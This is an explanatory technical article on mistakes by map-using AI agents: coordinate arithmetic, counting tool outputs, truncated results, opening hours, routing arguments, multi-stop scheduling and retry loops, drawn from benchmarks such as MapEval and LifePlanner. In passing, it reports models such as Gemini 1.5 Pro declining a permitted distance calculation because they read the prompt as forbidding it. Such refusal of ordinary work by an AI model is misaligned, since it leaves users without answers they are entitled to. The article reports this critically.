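MapEval's question about the straight-line distance between the Eiffel Tower and Mont Saint-Michel comes with both pairs of coordinates. The usual method is the haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere:

```
a = sin²(Δφ/2) + cos φ1 · cos φ2 · sin²(Δλ/2)
d = 2R · arcsin(√a)
```

Here φ is latitude, λ is longitude, Δ is the difference between the two places, and R is the Earth's radius, 6,371 km. The Earth isn't quite a sphere, but the formula is accurate to within 0.5% for most distances, according to Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, a test of how well models handle coordinates. For the two French landmarks it gives:

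```
Eiffel Tower         φ1 = 48.8584°   λ1 =  2.2945°
Mont Saint-Michel    φ2 = 48.6361°   λ2 = −1.5115°

Δφ = −0.2223°        sin²(Δφ/2)      = 0.0000038
Δλ = −3.8060°        sin²(Δλ/2)      = 0.0011027
                     cos φ1 · cos φ2 = 0.4348

a = 0.0000038 + 0.4348 × 0.0011027 = 0.0004832
d = 12,742 × arcsin(0.02198) = 280 km
```

The cosines are there because lines of longitude get closer together towards the poles. A model that leaves them out gets 424 km, the same wrong answer as one that swaps latitude and longitude. A model that keeps the cosines but drops the minus sign from Mont Saint-Michel's longitude gets just over 62 km.

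In the published example, the models' mistake was more basic. GPT-4o answered 280 km and Claude 3.5 Sonnet worked out 284 km, but Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 2 9B declined to calculate. Gemini replied that it would need external knowledge or tools. The prompt had told the models to use only the supplied data, and Gemini seems to have taken this to rule out the formula.

Claude's 4 km error did not make its answer wrong because the options were 230, 250, 280 and 310 km. Any estimate between 265 and 295 km is closest to the correct option, 280 km, so Claude could be off by about 5% and still choose correctly. If a user asked for the distance itself, the error would appear in the answer.

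### Compass direction

Another question is which direction the Seurasaari Open-Air Museum is from Helsinki Central Station. The bearing θ is the angle clockwise from north, so 90° is east and 270° is west. Point 1 is the user's starting point, here the station.

```
y = sin Δλ · cos φ2
x = cos φ1 · sin φ2 − sin φ1 · cos φ2 · cos Δλ
θ = atan2(y, x), plus 360° if the result is negative

Station   φ1 = 60.1719°   λ1 = 24.9414°
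Museum    φ2 = 60.1856°   λ2 = 24.8846°

y = −0.000493
x =  0.000239
θ = −64.1° + 360° = 295.9°
```

The options were the four main directions. The museum is about 3.1 km west and 1.5 km north of the station, which puts its bearing 26° north of west, so the answer is west. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared both coordinates and got it right. The other three models in the example answered north. They noticed that the museum has the higher latitude, but two ignored the longitude and one called it almost the same.

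The correct label changes with eight compass points instead of four. Northwest begins at 292.5°, so the museum counts as northwest of the station, but only by three degrees. An agent that writes its own answer can avoid the problem by writing "west, and slightly north". It also has to keep the two places in the right order, because the bearing from the museum to the station is about 116°, which is closest to east of the four main compass points.

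### The calculator experiment

Dihan and colleagues tested whether arithmetic was the main obstacle. They took 47 distance questions and 24 direction questions from the version of MapEval that supplies the data, and gave 11 models, all from 2024 or earlier, a calculator for haversine distances and bearings.

| Model | Distance, alone (%) | Distance, with calculator (%) | Gain (points) | Direction, alone (%) | Direction, with calculator (%) | Gain (points) |
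|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.06 | 85.11 | +34.0 | 91.67 | 95.83 | +4.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.94 | 61.70 | +12.8 | 66.67 | 95.83 | +29.2 |
| GPT-4o | 46.81 | 70.21 | +23.4 | 62.50 | 87.50 | +25.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 46.81 | 63.83 | +17.0 | 58.33 | 87.50 | +29.2 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 42.55 | 68.09 | +25.5 | 66.67 | 87.50 | +20.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40.43 | 76.59 | +36.2 | 58.33 | 91.67 | +33.3 |
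| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 38.29 | 72.34 | +34.0 | 62.50 | 91.67 | +29.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.29 | 59.57 | +21.3 | 33.33 | 79.17 | +45.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.04 | 78.72 | +44.7 | 29.17 | 91.67 | +62.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 29.79 | 68.09 | +38.3 | 37.50 | 75.00 | +37.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.15 | 55.32 | +36.2 | 20.83 | 62.50 | +41.7 |

The paper lists Llama 3.2 90B's distance score with the calculator as 68.90%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 47 gives that percentage. The table uses 68.09% (32 of 47), on the assumption that two digits were swapped.

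On average, the calculator raised accuracy from 40% to 69% on distance and from 53% to 86% on direction. Every model improved on both. Some of the gain may have come from models like Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had refused to calculate without a tool.

Even with the calculator, Claude missed 7 of the 47 distance questions, and the average model missed about 15. The model still has to choose which two places to measure and decide what to do with the result. Dihan and colleagues don't break down the remaining errors, so some may come from mistakes in the answer key.

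### How newer models do

Several newer models can do this arithmetic without a calculator. Truong and colleagues tested 14 models available by January 2026 without giving them tools. They let the models write out their working, but set reasoning to low or turned it off. The distance and bearing scores below are 100% minus the average percentage error, so 99.9% means the answers were off by 0.1% on average.

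| Model | Distance (%) | Bearing (%) | Choosing a compass direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99.9 | 99.8 | 46.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.8 | 90.9 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 80.4 | 67.3 | 65.5 |

Errors in the answer key may partly explain why GPT-5.1, which calculates bearings almost perfectly, is marked wrong on 29% of direction questions. One published example asks for the direction from a point at (0.0607, 34.28806) to one at (40.24678, −8.39402), with the four main directions as options. The paper's own formula gives a bearing of 321°, which is closer to north (39° away) than to west (51° away), but the answer marked correct is west. If many questions have this problem, the last column understates the models' accuracy.

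These tests used cities at least 50 km apart, and usually much further, so they don't measure how accurate the models are over a few streets, where the two coordinates differ only in the third or fourth decimal place. The models had more trouble with a related task, finding a point partway between two cities. GPT-5.1 scored 71.4% on this, and GPT-4.1 only 11.4%. An agent might need to do this when someone asks for a café halfway between two addresses.

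A model may also skip the calculation and rely on general knowledge. In a small test by Truong and colleagues, models placed Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, apparently because Canada is north of the United States. Portland is in fact almost two degrees further north, and the models got this right when the prompt included the coordinates. An agent should therefore look up coordinates even for cities the model knows well.

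In the most recent evidence, accuracy is close to perfect when the model has a tool to compute the bearing. In LimoBench, from November 2026, Choudhary and colleagues found that GPT-6 Luna chose the right one of eight compass points 20% of the time without tools and 100% of the time with them. Without tools the model also lacked the coordinates, so the comparison doesn't isolate its arithmetic. No published test seems to compare a late-2026 model with and without code on the same coordinates.

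Models also make mistakes about directions that users describe in words. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, asked 28 models questions such as where the lake is for someone walking along its east shore. The lake is to the west, whereas on the east shore of an island the sea is to the east. The best model, o1, got 92% right overall, but only 55% on questions about a road. For 11 of the models, the most common mistake was an answer 90 degrees off. A calculator doesn't help because the question contains no coordinates.

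### Straight-line distance and road distance

The haversine formula ignores roads, rivers and buildings, so it gives the wrong answer to "How far is it to drive?" A routing tool gives the wrong answer to the Mont Saint-Michel question because it follows roads. Both return a plausible number of kilometres, and an agent can't tell from the number alone which kind of distance it is.

A route can't be shorter than the straight line between its ends, so a search within 800 metres in a straight line will include every pharmacy within an 800-metre walk, plus some that are further on foot. If the list of results is complete, the agent can start with that search and then check the walking distance to each pharmacy.

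Second, a route shorter than the straight line between its endpoints must contain an error. In the Wellington example, the map tool gave the distance between the university and a hotel in a different suburb as one metre. An agent that compared this with the straight-line (haversine) distance would have caught the mistake if both places had the right coordinates, but not if the map had put them at the same point.

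### Counting and filtering

The 2024 models were poor at counting as well as trigonometry. Dihan and colleagues picked out 23 counting questions with the data supplied, and the best model, Gemma 2 27B, got 14 right (60.87%).

Four models gave wrong counts when asked about restaurants near St. Lawrence Market in Toronto. The published list gives opening hours for six restaurants, and five of them open on Monday. The models answered three, four, two and one. The first three left some restaurants out. The model that answered four missed Big Pita, which the model that answered three had found. The model that answered one counted only the restaurant that was open 24 hours, a stricter condition than the user's.

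Agents can also make mistakes when they filter places by rating. A restaurant rated exactly 4.0 meets the condition "at least 4.0" but not "above 4.0", which is the wording in one of MapEval's questions. An average rating also means little without the number of ratings behind it. In MapEval's data for a drive to Kuala Lumpur, one café has a rating of 5 from 7 people and another has a 4 from 836. A filter for places above 4.5 keeps only the first, which may not be what a user who asked for a "good" café wanted.

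A program can apply a condition to every entry without skipping any. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) measured how much using code helps. They asked 15 models 1,298 questions about real tool responses, mostly from travel and shopping services rather than maps. The models either read the response and answered directly, or wrote Python code to extract the answer. The table compares GPT-4o's answers under the two methods. In both cases, the prompt described the response's structure.

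| Task | Right answers that became wrong (%) | Wrong answers that became right (%) | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one value, such as the size of a hotel room | 14 | 1 | −13 |
| Filter, such as hotels with free parking | 8 | 26 | +18 |
| Combine entries, such as an average or a total | 2 | 40 | +38 |

An agent should therefore use code to count restaurants that are open on Monday, but it may do better to read a single museum's closing time directly. All 15 models were more accurate at filtering and combining data when they used code. Code can still fail when the data isn't in the expected form. For example, some prices were stored as text beginning with "USD", so code that treated them as numbers wouldn't work.

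When Kate and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand, one common error was taking the right kind of value from the wrong record, such as the size of a different room. An agent using a map tool might similarly give the opening hours of the next pharmacy on the list, and the answer would look normal because the hours are real.

### Long responses

A relevant line is easier to miss in a long tool response. When Kate and colleagues increased the length of the responses from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 7% and Mistral Large's fell by 91%. At 80,000 tokens, models generally did better when the right record was near the end, and moving it changed accuracy by 5% to 75%, depending on the model.

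Map responses are often much shorter than this. The longest text supplied with a MapEval question is 1,500 words. But a ReAct agent keeps the results of all its earlier calls, so by the end of a long task it may have to find one line among thousands.

Removing irrelevant data from tool responses helps. Kate and colleagues cut the average response from about 61,000 characters to 5,000, and the models they tested improved by 8 to 38 points. They used the known answer to decide what to keep, so a real agent would gain less.

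Requesting less data is often simpler. *LongFuncEval* (2025) creates long responses by merging the results of several calls, to imitate a search with fewer filters. An agent can do the reverse and add filters to its search, so that the map service narrows the results. LimoBench's own search tools can filter by category and area, and with them GPT-6 Luna scored 99.3% on searches within an area and 98.9% on finding the nearest places. No answer had more than ten places, so these scores don't show how well the model would handle a list of hundreds.

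### Lists that stop early

An agent can correctly count the places a map tool returns and still get the wrong total if the list is incomplete. Map services, including Google's agent tools, limit how many places they return. If the limit is 20 and the agent receives 20 places, there may be more.

The agent can still get an exact count if the results are sorted by distance and extend past the search radius. One MapEval question is how many convenience stores are within 400 metres of Tokyo Tower. Suppose the tool returns the 20 nearest stores in order of distance. If the last one is 550 metres away, every store on the map within 400 metres must be on the list, and the agent can count them. If the last one is 350 metres away, the agent can conclude only that there are at least 20. This check doesn't work on a list ranked by prominence.

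Filtering a cut-off list can miss places the tool didn't return. If 7 of the 20 stores returned are open, the agent can report that at least 7 are open. If none of the 20 is open, an unlisted store nearby still might be. The agent could cover the area with smaller circles, search each one, and remove duplicates by place ID, but this takes more calls.

The scaffold can also cut a response short. Kate and colleagues describe an earlier system that trimmed responses to 1,024 tokens. A list of 20 restaurants with a week of opening hours for each would barely fit within that limit and might lose its last few entries. Unless the scaffold notes the cut, the model cannot distinguish a truncated list from a complete one.

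### Opening hours and time zones

Opening hours that run past midnight are easy to misread. One restaurant near St. Lawrence Market is open from 11 AM to 2 AM on Saturdays and from 11 AM to 1 AM on Sundays. At 1:30 AM on a Sunday, it is still open under Saturday's hours, but an agent that checks only Sunday's hours will conclude that it is closed until 11 AM.

Listed hours are normally in the place's local time, and the user may be in a different time zone. The Great Pyramid of Giza is open from 8 AM to 4:30 PM. If someone in New York asks at 10 AM whether it is open now, an agent that compares 10 AM with those hours will answer yes, but it is normally 5 PM in Giza and the site is closed. The weekday can differ too. On Saturday evening in Los Angeles, it is already Sunday in Tokyo, so the agent needs Sunday's hours for a place there.

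To avoid both mistakes, the agent should convert the current time to the place's time zone before choosing which day's hours to read. How often agents fail to do this is unknown. MapEval's questions tend not to test it. In one, for example, a user at Toronto Zoo gives the day and time and asks how many nearby ATMs are open.

### When an attribute is missing

Sometimes the answer depends on something the record leaves out. Dihan and colleagues describe a place whose record lists lunch, dinner and vegetarian food. When asked whether it serves breakfast, many models answered that there wasn't enough information. Dihan and colleagues argue that the answer should be "No", as a person would infer from a list of meals without breakfast.

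When a place's record doesn't mention a feature, an agent can reasonably infer that the place lacks it if the record seems to list everything of that kind. The inference is much weaker for a feature such as wheelchair access, which may be unlisted only because nobody filled in the field. Other data can help settle the question. For example, a restaurant that opens at noon almost certainly doesn't serve breakfast.

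A model that always infers an answer would also fail MapEval's unanswerable questions. In one, the user asks for a good coffee shop on the left side of the road to Kuala Lumpur, but the data doesn't show which side any café is on. Gemini 1.5 Pro pointed this out, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended a café anyway. For the breakfast question, an agent can give the likely answer and the reason for it: "Probably not, because the listing mentions lunch and dinner but not breakfast."

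### Outdated and false listings

The agent may read a record correctly when the record is wrong. A restaurant may have changed its hours or closed, and a false listing may describe a business that was never at that address. Wrong records have the same format as correct ones, so the model can't tell them apart by format.

Current tests don't show how often outdated or false listings mislead agents. Bao and colleagues include incomplete results from the map service in their largest category of errors, data quality, but don't count outdated or false listings separately. MapEval can't measure the problem either, because its answer key comes from Google Maps. If a listing was already wrong when the annotators saved it, an agent that repeats the error is marked correct.

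Checking a second source can catch some of these errors, but agreement between the two sources is much weaker evidence if they share data. Suppose that 10% of listings in each of two directories show outdated hours, and that two outdated listings for the same place show the same old hours. If the directories are independent, they agree 82% of the time, and only 1.2% of the hours they agree on are wrong. If half of the second directory's entries are copied from the first, they agree 91% of the time, but 6% of those hours are wrong.

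A business's own website is usually a better check on its hours than another directory, and recent reviews may mention that it has moved or closed. If the sources disagree, the agent can give both sets of hours and suggest that the user phone ahead. False listings are harder to catch because their creators can also set up a matching website and phone number. To catch them, the agent needs evidence that the creators don't control, such as an official business register.

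## Errors in routes, travel times and multi-stop schedules

After an agent finds the right places and reads their records correctly, it may still have to plan a route between them. Users often say only where they want to go, so the agent has to choose most of the routing call's arguments or leave them at their defaults.

| Argument | If the agent gets it wrong | If the agent leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
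| Origin or destination | a real route between other places | an error |
| Stops on the way | a detour to the wrong place | a direct route that skips the stop |
| Travel mode | the duration of a different kind of journey | an error or the service's default mode |
| Departure time | traffic or timetables for another hour | usually a route for the present moment |
| Options, such as avoiding tolls | a route with the wrong restrictions | the ordinary route, tolls included |

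Only a missing origin or destination reliably produces an error. The other mistakes return a route that looks normal.

A trip may use different modes of travel for different legs. In *MapEval API*, the published file of MapEval's questions and answers, a user in Kolkata walks from a hotel to a science museum, drives to a hospital and walks back. The correct answer is 2 hours 13 minutes. In another question, the same first two legs take 24 minutes by car, so an agent that used driving times for every leg would probably be wrong by well over an hour.

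Routing tools also differ in the arguments they accept. According to Song and colleagues' summary of the Amap tools in MobilityBench, only the driving tool accepts stops, and only the public transport tool accepts a departure time. An agent planning a walk with three stops therefore has to request each leg separately and add up the times.

The missing departure time matters for requests such as "I must arrive at the airport by 7:30; when should I leave?", one of MobilityBench's examples. Suppose the user asks at 3 PM about a flight that evening, and the drive currently takes 40 minutes. The agent subtracts 40 minutes and suggests leaving at 6:50. If the drive takes an hour in evening traffic, the user arrives 20 minutes late. MobilityBench can't detect this error because its replay sandbox returns recorded traffic. An agent that can't request a travel time for a future departure can at least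 tell the user that its estimate uses current traffic.

### Preferences the service doesn't support

Another example request in MobilityBench is for a route to the airport "with the fewest traffic lights". The driving tool's listed preferences are avoiding highways and avoiding tolls, so the agent has no obvious way to pass on this preference. If it requests an ordinary route and presents the result, it drops the preference without telling the user. The call is valid, and nothing in the response indicates that the route was chosen without regard to traffic lights.

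Choosing the closest available option can make things worse. Highways have few traffic lights, so a route that avoids them will probably have more.

Sometimes the agent can't specify a user's preference in the call but can check it in the result. For example, the public transport tool lets the agent prefer the subway but not require Metro Line 2. It returns the lines on each route, so the agent can look for Line 2 there. The tool can also minimise transfers, but the route with the fewest may still have two. If the user asked for at most one, the agent has to count the transfers and report that it found no suitable route.

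A request for the cheapest route is hard to answer because avoiding tolls may lead to a detour that costs more in fuel than the toll, and a bus may be cheaper than driving either route. The agent needs to compare costs across modes of transport or say which costs it left out.

A scaffold could therefore require the model to list the user's preferences and mark each one as an argument in the call, a check on the result, or something the agent can't guarantee. The agent would tell the user about any in the last group. If the full response includes the number of traffic lights on each route, the agent could compare several routes. Otherwise, it should give the ordinary route and say that it couldn't minimise the number of lights.

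Song and colleagues found that, of their task families, models were most likely to fail on requests with preferences. These include standard options, such as avoiding tolls, and constraints on the route itself, such as an excluded road. Plan-and-execute agents did best on these requests, although ReAct agents generally passed more requests overall. The paper presents the results for each family in radar charts and gives no figures for them in the text.

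Preferences can't explain all the failures, however. Two of the test's 11 categories involve preferences, which is 18% of the test if all the categories are the same size. Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the whole test under ReAct, so even if it failed every request with a preference, about two-fifths of its failures came from other requests.

### Recent scores on routes and trips

MobilityBench's multi-stop requests specify the order of the stops, so they don't test whether agents can choose it. *LifePlanner* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests ten recent models on this. Its database contains more than 3,600 places in an urban area of about 10 square kilometres, along with roughly 200,000 social media posts and comments. In one example, a driver wants to visit a venue with short-legged dogs and a popular lakeside sunset spot, reach each one while it is open, and drive for as little time as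 possible.

An easy task needs one lookup. A medium task needs several lookups and a calculation, and a hard task adds constraints and preferences, some of them only implied. The table lists six of the models and the percentage of tasks each one solved.

| Model | Routes, easy | Routes, medium | Routes, hard | Trips, medium | Trips, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 69.8 | 25.7 |
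| GLM-5.1 | 99.0 | 56.0 | 32.3 | 73.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 98.0 | 44.0 | 35.5 | 69.8 | 25.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 36.0 | 35.5 | 64.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.0 | 44.0 | 29.0 | 66.0 | 28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 41.5 | 14.3 |

There are only 31 hard routes and 35 hard trips, so each task is worth about three percentage points and the small differences between models could be chance. The drop from easy to hard routes is far too large to be chance. The scores don't estimate how often agents fail in everyday use, because the requests are synthetic and a task counts as solved only if the agent meets every applicable criterion.

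Dong and colleagues also scored the order of the stops. The average score across all ten models fell from 84.7 on medium tasks to 44.7 on hard ones. Some of this drop comes from choosing the wrong places, because the formula multiplies the share of correctly ordered pairs by the overlap between the agent's places and the reference places. An agent that finds two of the three correct places, adds a wrong one and puts the two correct places in the right order scores only 50.

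One published failure is clearly about scheduling. The agent chose the shortest trip between several shops without considering which of them closed first.

### Four sights in Tokyo

MapEval includes a question about Tokyo that is small enough to solve by hand. A traveller leaves a hostel in Asakusa at 7 AM with 3.5 hours to spare and wants to spend 1 hour at Senso-ji Temple, 1.5 hours at Shibuya Crossing, 2 hours in Ueno Park and 1.5 hours at Tokyo Skytree. The task is to find how many of these four places the traveller can visit on foot.

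Claude 3.5 Sonnet tested the sights in the order listed. The walk to Senso-ji takes 4 minutes, so the traveller would leave the temple at 8:04 with 2 hours 26 minutes left. The walk from there to Shibuya takes 2 hours 52 minutes, which is too long for the time left. Claude concluded that the traveller could visit only one place, without considering whether Ueno Park or Skytree would fit instead of Shibuya.

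The three shortest visits add up to 240 minutes, which is over the 210-minute limit, so the agent can rule out visiting three sights without looking up any walking times. That leaves six pairs to check.

| Pair | Visits (minutes) | Left for walking (minutes) | Can it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senso-ji and Skytree | 150 | 60 | possibly |
| Senso-ji and Shibuya | 150 | 60 | no, the walk between them takes 172 minutes |
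| Senso-ji and Ueno Park | 180 | 30 | possibly |
| Shibuya and Skytree | 180 | 30 | no, Shibuya is too far from the hostel |
| Shibuya and Ueno Park | 210 | 0 | no |
| Ueno Park and Skytree | 210 | 0 | no |

After Senso-ji, the traveller has 56 minutes to walk to Skytree, about 1.4 km away in a straight line. That is plenty of time at the pace of one walk in Claude's trajectory, which covers 3.5 km in 51 minutes. The traveller would have 26 minutes to reach Ueno Park, roughly 2 km from the temple. At the same pace, 26 minutes is enough for about 1.8 km, so whether the walk fits may depend on which point in the park the map uses.

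The agent also has to check opening hours. To finish a 90-minute visit by 10:30, the traveller must enter Skytree by 9:00. If Skytree opens later, this pair doesn't fit either, and the answer may be one after all. Claude's final calculation doesn't mention opening hours, so even if "one" is correct, Claude's reasoning was incomplete.

The answer to a similar question about Sydney supports choosing the best combination of places rather than following the listed order. The user has 5 hours to visit the Opera House (1 hour), Bondi Beach (2 hours), the Royal Botanic Garden (1.5 hours) and Sydney Tower (1 hour) by public transport. The answer in *MapEval API* is three places. The first three visits take 4.5 hours, and the remaining half hour isn't enough to travel to Bondi and back. Without Bondi, the other three take 3.5 hours and leave 90 minutes for travel.

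A general procedure looks like this:

```
for each set of places, largest sets first:
    skip the set if the visits alone take too long
    for each order of the places in the set:
        for each place in turn:
            arrival = previous departure + travel time
            start   = the later of arrival and opening time
            leave   = start + length of visit
            reject this order if leave is after closing time
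        accept this order if the last visit ends within the limit
```

With four sights, there are 64 ways to choose and order one or more of them. The program needs at most 16 travel times, four from the hostel and 12 between the sights. It also needs the travel times back to the hostel if the traveller has to return within the limit, which is unclear from the Tokyo question.

### Working back from a closing time

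Some users want to know the latest time they can leave home. For a single stop, the agent has to subtract the length of the visit and the travel time from the closing time. Dihan and colleagues report that models frequently got even this calculation wrong.

With several stops in a fixed order, the agent starts at the last one and works backwards. Let C be a stop's closing time, V the length of the visit, T₀ the travel time from home to the first stop, and Tᵢ the travel time from stop *i* to the next. The latest time S at which each visit can start is:

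```
last stop:         Sₙ = Cₙ − Vₙ
earlier stops:     Sᵢ = the earlier of  Cᵢ − Vᵢ  and  Sᵢ₊₁ − Tᵢ − Vᵢ
latest departure = S₁ − T₀
```

If any of these start times is before the place opens, no departure time works.

In another Sydney question, a user plans to drive from home to The Rocks, Bondi Beach and the Royal Botanic Garden, in that order, and to leave the garden before it closes. The stops last 30 minutes, one hour and two hours. The answer in the file is to leave home at 1:37 PM, which fits a 6 PM closing time and 53 minutes of driving. The split of those 53 minutes among the three drives below is invented.

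```
Royal Botanic Garden   start by 4:00 PM   leave by 6:00 PM
    19-minute drive from Bondi Beach
Bondi Beach            start by 2:41 PM   leave by 3:41 PM
    22-minute drive from The Rocks
The Rocks              start by 1:49 PM   leave by 2:19 PM
    12-minute drive from home
Home                                      leave by 1:37 PM
```

A model that forgets the hour at Bondi gets 2:37 PM, which is also one of the answer options.

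An error in one leg affects every later stop. If the drive to Bondi takes 37 minutes instead of 22, the user arrives there at 2:56 and reaches the garden at 4:15. The user then has to cut the last visit by 15 minutes to leave by closing time. This happens even if the agent calculated every other leg correctly, because the plan has no spare time.

Spare time in a schedule can keep a travel-time error from affecting later stops. In a question about Rome, a tourist visits the Colosseum and the Trevi Fountain before a guided tour at 3 PM, and the answer leaves 1 hour 58 minutes for lunch. If one journey takes 15 minutes longer than expected, lunch is shorter but the tourist still makes the tour. Public transport can make a delay longer, because someone who misses an hourly bus by five minutes loses an hour. An agent should therefore say how much spare time a plan has, especially before a booking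 or the last train.

### Why trip scores rose while routing scores fell

In MapEval's tests of models from 2024 and earlier, the best score on routing questions fell from 75.76% to 65.15% when models had to fetch the map data with tools, but the best score on trips with several stops rose from 49.25% to 71.64%. Dihan and colleagues attribute the rise to step-by-step reasoning with the tools.

With tools, five of the 11 models tested on both versions did better on trips and six did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 22 points on trips, while Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 13. All 11 models did worse on routing with tools.

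The table shows how many questions Claude got right on the version without answer options. These results help separate the effect of the tools from the effect of the reasoning.

| Question type | Data supplied, with options | Data supplied, no options | Tools, with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing (66 questions) | 50 | 46 | 43 |
| Trips (67 questions) | 33 | 45 | 48 |

Claude's trip score rose by 12 questions without any tools. Adding tools and restoring the options raised it by only three more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tools therefore can't be the main reason for the improvement.

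The answer format is a more likely cause. When the data came with options, the prompt asked for the option number before the explanation, so a model that followed the format had to choose before writing out its calculations. A ReAct agent can work out the schedule in its thoughts before it answers. When there were no options, Claude could probably do the same. This supports the part of Dihan and colleagues' explanation about working step by step, but a model can do that without calling a map tool.

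This evidence is limited because only Claude took the version without options, and the grading model may have accepted sensible schedules that differed from the answer key. The grading model wasn't lenient on every type of question, though, since Claude's scores on questions about individual places and nearby places fell by about 30 points in the same experiment.

Working step by step helps less with routing questions. Many can be answered with one fact from a list of directions, such as where to turn after reaching a particular road. A model that is given the directions only has to find the right line, while one that uses tools has to request the correct journey and pick the route the user named. Some agents repeated the same request when no route existed.

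Errors in tool calls may have kept weaker models from benefiting from step-by-step work. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 19 of the trip questions correctly when it was given the data and 13 when it used tools as a ReAct agent. It answered 29 correctly in the Chameleon scaffold, which also uses tools.

### When to hand the schedule to a solver

Step-by-step reasoning becomes unreliable as the number of possible schedules grows. There are 64 ways to choose and order one or more stops from four places, and 109,600 ways from eight. A language model can't write out that many, but a short program can check them in seconds. For larger problems, a program called a solver can search for the best plan under a set of constraints, ruling out many combinations without testing each one.

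*MapEval API* includes a question about the most efficient order for walking between four sights in Cusco, Peru. The option marked correct lists a total of 49 minutes, but two other options list 37 and 48, so either those shorter times are wrong or the answer key is. An agent that picks the shortest listed time will be marked wrong, so it has to fetch the travel times and compute each total itself.

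There is little direct evidence on how much solvers help map agents. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that solver-based methods soon solved TravelPlanner, an early test in which agents plan trips of several days within a budget. The paper attributes this partly to the test's relatively simple tasks and constraints, and gives no scores. Language models on their own still do poorly on the test. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a success rate below 15% for Kimi K2.5.

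The contrast suggests a large gain from solvers, but the comparison isn't controlled, and the methods may differ in other ways. Training can also improve results without a solver. Wu and colleagues trained a much smaller model on similar planning tasks, and it succeeded on 62.8% of the test.

*LifePlanner* would allow a more direct test of how many failures come from ordering the stops. Dong and colleagues gave the agent that created the tasks a tool for trying different orders, but they didn't give it to the agents they tested. The test would run the same models with and without that tool.

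Until someone runs such a test, the arithmetic is the best guide. With two stops and no deadlines, the model can compare both orders itself. With three or more stops in no fixed order, or several closing times to meet, a program is safer. If the user has already set the order, the agent only needs to calculate the schedule, which it can also do in code.

Travel time lookups may become the main cost, because some services charge for each one and eight places can require 64. The agent can make fewer lookups by first removing places that are too far away even in a straight line, as Shibuya is in the Tokyo question.

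The solver can use only the constraints the model gives it. If the model leaves out the closing times, the solver will find the shortest trip and make the same mistake as the agent in *LifePlanner*. The model also has to turn vague wishes into constraints the solver can use. "Not too much walking" might become a limit of 5 km, but the user should see that number and be able to change it.

If no schedule meets every constraint, the program can report this, and the agent can then test which change would make the trip possible. For the traveller in Tokyo, the change might be a shorter visit to Ueno Park or a later start at Skytree.

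## Empty results, tool errors and repeated calls

When a map call doesn't return the data the agent needs, the agent has to decide whether to repeat the call, change it or stop. The right choice depends on what the call returned.

| Response | What it means | Could the same call soon work? | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected call | the arguments break one of the tool's rules | no | correct the argument that broke the rule |
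| Empty list | the map has no match for this exact search | no | check the location and the search terms, then consider whether "none" is the answer |
| "No route" | the service can't connect these two points by this mode of travel | no | check both places, then try another mode if the user would accept it |
| Timeout | no reply came in time | yes | wait briefly and send the same call again |
| Rate limit | this agent, or others on the same account, sent too many requests | yes | wait longer, then send fewer calls at once |

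Repeating an unchanged call makes sense only after a timeout or a rate limit. An agent that treats all five responses alike can waste time and mislead the user. For example, if it reads a timeout as an empty list, it may report that there is no pharmacy nearby when the search never finished.

A "no route" response can be a sign of an earlier mistake. For example, an agent that swaps the Eiffel Tower's latitude and longitude gets a point in the Indian Ocean, and no road leads from there to Mont Saint-Michel. Changing the travel mode won't help, so the agent should check the coordinates first.

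The scaffold can handle timeouts and rate limits by waiting and retrying without involving the model, because these errors require no judgement about the user's question. Retrying a map lookup is safe because it only reads data. Retrying a restaurant booking could book twice, because the first request may have gone through even though the reply never arrived.

An agent can hit a rate limit without making a mistake. Finding the best order for eight stops can require looking up 64 travel times, so five users who ask at the same moment could exceed Google's limit of 300 routing requests a minute.

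If the scaffold doesn't handle the wait, the model needs a way to pause. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 108 tasks across 32 applications, including Google Maps, and gave them a "sleep" tool. Each pause uses one of the agent's turns.

### How an agent gets stuck

Imagine a request for a bus route between two villages that have no bus service.

1. The model requests a route with the two place IDs and the mode "transit".
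2. The service finds no route, and the scaffold adds that result to the record.
3. The model reads the record, sees that it still has no route, and writes the same call again.
4. The service returns the same result.
5. The agent repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches the scaffold's step limit, and the run ends without an answer.

An agent that keeps repeating a failed call is unlikely to stop by chance, because agents often run at a low temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words. Song and colleagues set it to 0.1 in MobilityBench. Each repeat also adds another copy of the failed call to the record, which may make the model more likely to write it again.

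Dihan and colleagues saw these loops mostly in routing questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo reached the step limit on 16 of MapEval-API's 300 questions, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet never reached it. Both models are now old, so the counts are mainly of historical interest.

Even for GPT-3.5 Turbo, loops accounted for only 16 of 218 wrong answers (7%). The Chameleon scaffold, which Dihan and colleagues credit with preventing loops, raised the model's correct answers from 82 to 148. If Chameleon had prevented all 16 loops and answered those questions correctly, that would explain only 16 of the 66 additional correct answers.

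### Repeated calls in Behavior2Trip

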